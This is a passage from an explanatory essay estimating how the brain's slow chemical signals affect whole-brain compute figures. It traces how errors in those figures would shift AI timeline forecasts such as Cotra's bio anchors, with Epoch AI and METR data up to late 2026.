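Event-driven updates don't always take less computation. In Benna and Fusi's model, the variables at each synapse form a chain that works like a row of tanks joined by pipes. New learning quickly changes the level in the first tank, but the slower tanks fill only if the change persists. The slower tanks also push the first tank back towards its older level, so a brief experience doesn't erase an old memory.

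The fast and slow variables constantly affect their neighbours, so a program can't let each one decay separately between spikes. To calculate their exact values at the next spike, it could multiply all 30 variables by a 30-by-30 matrix, which takes about 1,800 FLOPs per spike, or 180 to 1,800 FLOP/s per synapse. Updating each variable on its own schedule takes only about 10 FLOP/s per synapse, or 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

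### The crab's stomach

Marder's objection comes from decades of work on the stomatogastric ganglion, the 30-neuron circuit in the crustacean stomach. It produces two rhythms, the pyloric and the gastric mill, which control muscle movements. Neuroscientists had a wiring diagram for the pyloric rhythm by 1980, and its three-phase pattern isn't hard to model. The circuit is useful because Marder can identify each neuron and tell whether the circuit is working.

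About 30 neuromodulators move the circuit between modes of operation. Marblestone finds this reassuring because, he says, the fast computation in any one mode is fairly easy to understand, and perhaps the whole brain is like that. Marder is more interested in the transitions between modes. In Open Philanthropy's notes, she compares them to changing gait, where a model shouldn't fall over as it goes from a walk to a run. Fast activity changes the slow processes, which in turn change what is available to the fast ones, so the circuit is never really stationary.

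Marder traces the customary division between fast and slow partly to a time when it was impractical to simulate long periods in steps short enough to capture fast events. That limit was on the total number of operations in a run, whereas a brain-compute estimate counts operations per second and already assumes that every neuron runs continuously. Simulating a year takes far more FLOPs than simulating a minute, but no more FLOP/s if both simulations run in real time.

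The remaining question is how often a model has to update the slow variables. Suppose each neuron has one slow variable, and the model updates it every 0.1 milliseconds, in step with a Hodgkin-Huxley model of the neuron. At 10 FLOPs per update, the slow variables of the brain's 1e11 neurons would need 1e16 FLOP/s. That is about a tenth of the 1e17 FLOP/s needed for the Hodgkin-Huxley models themselves, but ten times a whole-brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s. At this update rate, Marder's objection would add little to a high estimate but would greatly increase a low one.

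### Different steps for different speeds

A model can let slow and fast processes interact without updating them equally often. Numerical analysts call this multirate integration. With one slow variable per neuron, it could work like this:

1. The program holds the slow variable steady and runs the neuron for 100 steps of 0.1 milliseconds.
2. During those steps, it adds up whatever the slow variable responds to, such as the neuron's spikes.
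3. After 10 milliseconds, it uses the total to update the slow variable once.
4. It passes the new value back to the neuron and starts again.

Each process still affects the other 100 times a second, whereas the shortcut that Marder criticises keeps the modulator fixed. The slow variables now take 1e14 FLOP/s instead of 1e16, and shortening the fast steps doesn't raise this figure. Carlsmith mentions simulations of simple neurons that needed steps of 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce some properties of networks. Updating the slow variables that often would take 1e18 FLOP/s across the brain.

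Step 2 is another case of fast record-keeping. Counting spikes takes at most 1e11 additions per second across the brain. If the slow variable responds to the voltage itself, the program must do an addition for each neuron at every fast step, which takes 1e15 FLOP/s with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. That is less than 1% of the compute for the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and a simpler neuron model with steps of 1 millisecond would reduce the record-keeping to 1e14 FLOP/s.

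Simulating the crab's circuit as 30 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons takes about 3.6e7 FLOP/s. Suppose that the 30 modulators each have one level, that each affects all 30 neurons, and that computing each effect takes 2 FLOPs. Updating the levels and effects every 0.1 milliseconds then takes 2.1e7 FLOP/s, more than half as much as the neurons. Updating them 100 times per second takes 2.1e5 FLOP/s, or about 0.6% as much as the neurons.

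Holding a slow variable constant between updates introduces an error, which matters most when the circuit is about to switch modes. If a modulator is rising steadily towards the level at which the rhythm changes, the program responds up to 10 milliseconds late. That seems tolerable for a rhythm that repeats about once a second. The error could grow if a small change in the slow variable greatly altered the neurons' firing, which in turn pushed the slow variable further. Exchanging values more often would correct this, and the program would have to do so only while the circuit was close to such a point.

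Small errors can also spread through a network. When Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues added a single spike to a simulation, the firing pattern gradually diverged from the original. The network's error on its task changed measurably but remained small. A model that had to reproduce each spike would fail with any method, because even rounding errors can shift a spike. There is more room for error if the model only has to perform the task, although a learning task in a small network is a much easier test than a change of gait.

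The crab circuit is small enough for a direct test of multirate integration. Researchers could run a detailed model of it twice, once with every variable updated every 0.1 milliseconds and once with the modulators updated only every 10 milliseconds, and compare how the model moves from one rhythm to another. In both runs, the model neurons would need enough kinds of ion channel to make smooth transitions.

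## What would an error here change in AI forecasts?

Slow signals could add a few percent to Carlsmith's figure or multiply it by a thousand, depending on how finely a model has to track them. The figure matters most to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. When she announced the forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of its inputs were still unsettled.

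### From a brain to a date

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She explained the calculation in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP:

1. She starts from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain.
2. She raises that tenfold to get the size of the model. A transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, which saves a factor of about ten, but human designs tend to be about a hundred times less efficient than evolution's.
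3. She multiplies the result by the amount of experience the model needs in training.
4. She works out when someone could pay for that many FLOPs, given trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending.

The third step is very uncertain because it depends on how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that plays a strategy game may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses.

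She therefore uses several versions of the calculation, which she calls anchors. The table is based on a 2022 guide to her report, written by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | Basis for the training compute | Median FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's compute from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 1e32 | 15% |
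| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to a million seconds | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after a million to a billion seconds | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The compute of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

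She told Filan that the brain's FLOP/s is the most important parameter because every anchor depends on it. But her estimates of the training requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error changes the probabilities only slightly. She assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half, and better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three. Together, these trends shrink the gap between the compute required and the compute developers can afford about 2.5-fold per year. If every anchor rose tenfold, the forecast dates would be about two and a half years later. Her probability rises by roughly two percentage points per year between 2030 and 2050, so the 2050 figure would fall by about five points.

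In the three horizon anchors, an error in the brain estimate can affect training compute twice, through the compute needed per data point and through the amount of data. Cotra assumed that a model with more FLOP/s has more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and that more parameters need more data. If the data grow in proportion, a tenfold error in the brain estimate becomes a hundredfold error in training compute. That would exaggerate the effect of slow signals, because a model computes dopamine levels and eligibility traces as it runs and doesn't have to learn them.

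*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra recalled that her 2020 figure for 2036 had been about 15%. Her view of the brain hadn't changed, but she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the faster research would soon deliver the rest. A model that did only this could be smaller and could train on shorter tasks. She also no longer thought that the first transformative models had to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, the ability that dopamine and eligibility traces seem to support.

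She corrected her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by nearly a factor of ten. An error that size would roughly cancel a tenfold underestimate of the brain's compute.

### Turning a factor into years

If the compute that developers use grows at a steady rate, the delay that an underestimate causes is

years of delay = log(size of the error) ÷ log(growth per year)

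According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, so if astrocytes alone doubled the estimate of the brain's compute, training compute would reach the threshold based on that estimate about five months later. The table gives the delay for larger errors at this and other growth rates.

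| Growth per year | What grows at that rate | 10 times too low | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7× | Compute and better algorithms combined | 1.0 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 5× | Compute for frontier training runs | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 3.6× | The same, if runs stop getting longer | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 2.5× | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
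| 1.5× | Chip performance per dollar | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | 17.3 years |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six for the fivefold annual growth rate, so the delay from a tenfold error varies only from 1.3 to 1.7 years. A change in the trend would matter more. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies have also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI argues that once they hold a larger share of the total, their growth will depend more on how fast the world makes chips.

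The last row of the table applies to running a finished model. A company can spend more to train a bigger model, but spending more doesn't make each copy cheaper to run. If a digital worker needs 100 times the expected FLOP/s, its hourly cost stays too high until chips or algorithms improve.

The conversion also assumes that an AI system needs whatever the brain's slow signals compute. If engineers can get the same performance without that computation, even a brain estimate that is far too low would not change the forecast dates.

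An error in a growth rate compounds each year, unlike an error in the estimate of the brain's computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast dates to algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient per year, but they improved by about 200%. Efficiency therefore outgrew her forecast by a factor of about 2.3 per year, or about 65 over five years. Underestimating the brain's computation by a factor of 65 would have roughly cancelled that error.

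### Memory, data traffic and discovery

Storing one four-byte slow variable for each of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses takes 0.4 to 4 petabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which is fast enough to match a brain by Carlsmith's figure. But each chip has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the slow variables would take 5,000 to 50,000 of them.

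The slow variable takes up as much space as the synaptic weights, so it doubles the storage needed. A programmer could reduce this by storing each value in one byte. If fine-grained glia raised storage tenfold, as Sandberg and Bostrom thought possible, a smaller number format wouldn't be enough.

The computer also has to move these numbers between memory and processor. Reading and rewriting every variable once a second means moving 800 to 8,000 terabytes per second. An H100 moves about 3.4 terabytes per second, so the traffic would need roughly 240 to 2,400 chips, while the arithmetic, at 10 FLOPs per update, would need one to ten. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's AI chips could together move 70 million terabytes per second by March 2026, enough for about 9,000 to 90,000 such brains, and that total was growing 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, if the traffic were ten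 times higher than estimated, the world's chips would be able to run a given number of these brains about 1.6 years later.

The computation needed to find a human-level program is harder to estimate than the computation needed to run it. Cotra told Filan that forecasters in the 1990s, such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. They had estimated when a brain-sized computer would become cheap, and she thinks they underestimated how hard it would be to find the program to run on it. With her training requirement, she tries to estimate how much computation that search would take.

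Slow signals could take few operations to run but a long time to find. A system without some equivalent of eligibility traces might need far more examples to learn from late rewards, or might need people to design intermediate rewards for it. In Cotra's table, the long-horizon anchor needs 100,000 times as much training compute as the short-horizon one, which is about seven years of growth at fivefold per year. Nobody has shown that slow signals account for any of that gap, but it is much larger than most errors in counting their FLOPs. Research time can't be converted into years of compute growth in this way, because a missing idea might turn up next month or not for decades.

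### A forecast of less than one percent

Some sceptics of short timelines start from a much higher estimate of the brain's computation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts it at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's preferred value. For slow signals to account for 1e20 FLOP/s, each neuron would need 1e9 FLOP/s, a thousand times what Bhalla's estimate of chemical computation implies at one FLOP per step.

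"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" considers whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at human cost or less, with a limit of $25 an hour. It estimates that current hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and forecasts an improvement of no more than two orders of magnitude within 15 years. But the amount of compute AI needs is uncertain, and the paper gives an 80% chance that it is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction. Given this uncertainty, it estimates a 16% chance that running costs will fall far enough.

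The forecast multiplies that probability by nine others to get 0.4%. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, the result would rise only to 2.5%. The 46% chance that chip and power production grows enough also depends partly on the compute required, and if that growth were certain too, the result would be 5.4%. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from the other probabilities, including a 40% chance that AI learns faster than people, a 60% chance of cheap and capable robots, and a 70% chance each of avoiding derailment by regulation and by war.

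The forecast could still prove right, since its deadline is 16 years away as of late 2026. But the brain figure already looks like a poor guide to how much computing power AI needs. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5e21 FLOP/s. If a brain takes 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, the whole data centre could run between 1 and 15 brains.

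In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on one of the internal platforms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to company measurements summarised by Globaia, a site that charts AI progress. Even if these agents had computing power equal to all of Colossus 2, each would have had about 5e16 FLOP/s, 2,000 times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure for a brain. The agents can't do everything a person can, and 5e16 is within the four orders of magnitude that the two forecasters allowed. But it is near the bottom of that range, and each agent probably had less.

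### What current AI systems show

As far as their developers have disclosed, none of the leading AI systems contains anything modelled on glia or on chemicals that spread between cells. They can still do much work that people find demanding. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. On Globaia's chart of METR's data, this time rises from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing very large software projects when the results are easy to check.

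AI systems also do some of the work of building AI. Anthropic divided its research and engineering into 378 kinds of task, and by its ratings Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of the task from a high-level request and a person then approved the result. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully automated.

This evidence favours leaving slow signals out of a compute estimate, at least for tasks like these. It doesn't show that glia do little in a brain, because engineers may have achieved the same result in a different way. For example, Kozachkov and colleagues' astrocyte model is close to the self-attention that these systems already use.

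Training compute is harder to interpret. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5e26 FLOPs. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 1e24 FLOPs in 30 years, about 1/500 as many. Current methods may learn much less efficiently than a brain, perhaps partly because they lack slow signals. Or the brain may use hundreds of times more compute than Carlsmith thought. Grok 4 also learned from far more text than anyone could read, so the two amounts of compute don't produce the same result. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

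The case for slow signals is strongest where a person would learn on the job. A new shop manager is usually much better at the job after six months, and neuromodulators help determine which experiences leave lasting changes in the brain. Developers generally freeze a model's weights before releasing it, though it can still take in new information through its working context or notes it saves.

Some of the weaknesses reported in 2026 fit this picture. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a video from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists AI's continuing struggle to run a business among its evidence. According to Globaia's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers there did describe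 "signs of life".

Poor learning during use is only one possible cause. A business has vague goals and late results, so it offers few of the quick, checkable rewards that developers train on. AI systems are also getting better at long tasks without changing their weights, which suggests that notes and a large working context can replace some of what a person would learn.

Letting a model learn as it works might not take much more compute. Running a network forwards and backwards takes about three times as many operations as running it forwards, so training once on each new experience would roughly triple the compute needed to run the model. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is about eight months of growth. Developers would still need a way to choose what is worth learning and to avoid overwriting old skills, which is the problem that Benna and Fusi's slow variables are meant to solve.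 If ordinary training during use were enough, that would count against the idea that AI needs anything like the brain's slow chemistry.

### What forecasters use in 2026

Brain estimates play a smaller role in AI forecasts than they did in 2020. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030. This kind of forecast still depends on a brain estimate. If that estimate were a hundred times too low, the date would move to about 2032 at the combined growth rate of 10.7 times per year. Other work from 2026 uses the brain figure to count digital minds, not to predict when they will arrive.

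Most of the evidence that 80,000 Hours lists for the year's shift in timelines is about AI itself, such as revenue, METR's graph of task length, a breakthrough in mathematics and the use of AI to build AI. Cotra, who now works at METR, has moved the same way. In November she concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which she had not worked on, that the company had already crossed its safety threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

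METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The public can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's estimate into its model on 10 November. Globaia reports that all six authors now expect an AI in 2027 that can do all of a company's coding and match its best researchers' judgement about what to try. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI at least as good as the best human experts at almost every cognitive task arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated regulation and other delays as reasons their date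 might be missed.

A mistake about glia or dopamine wouldn't change any of these measurements. It could still make the extrapolation wrong if progress on well-specified tasks doesn't carry over to work that people learn by doing. Globaia also cites writers at the publication Scheme who think a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-reinforcing loop does. If the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027. Underestimating the brain's computation a hundredfold would cause a similar delay of about three years.
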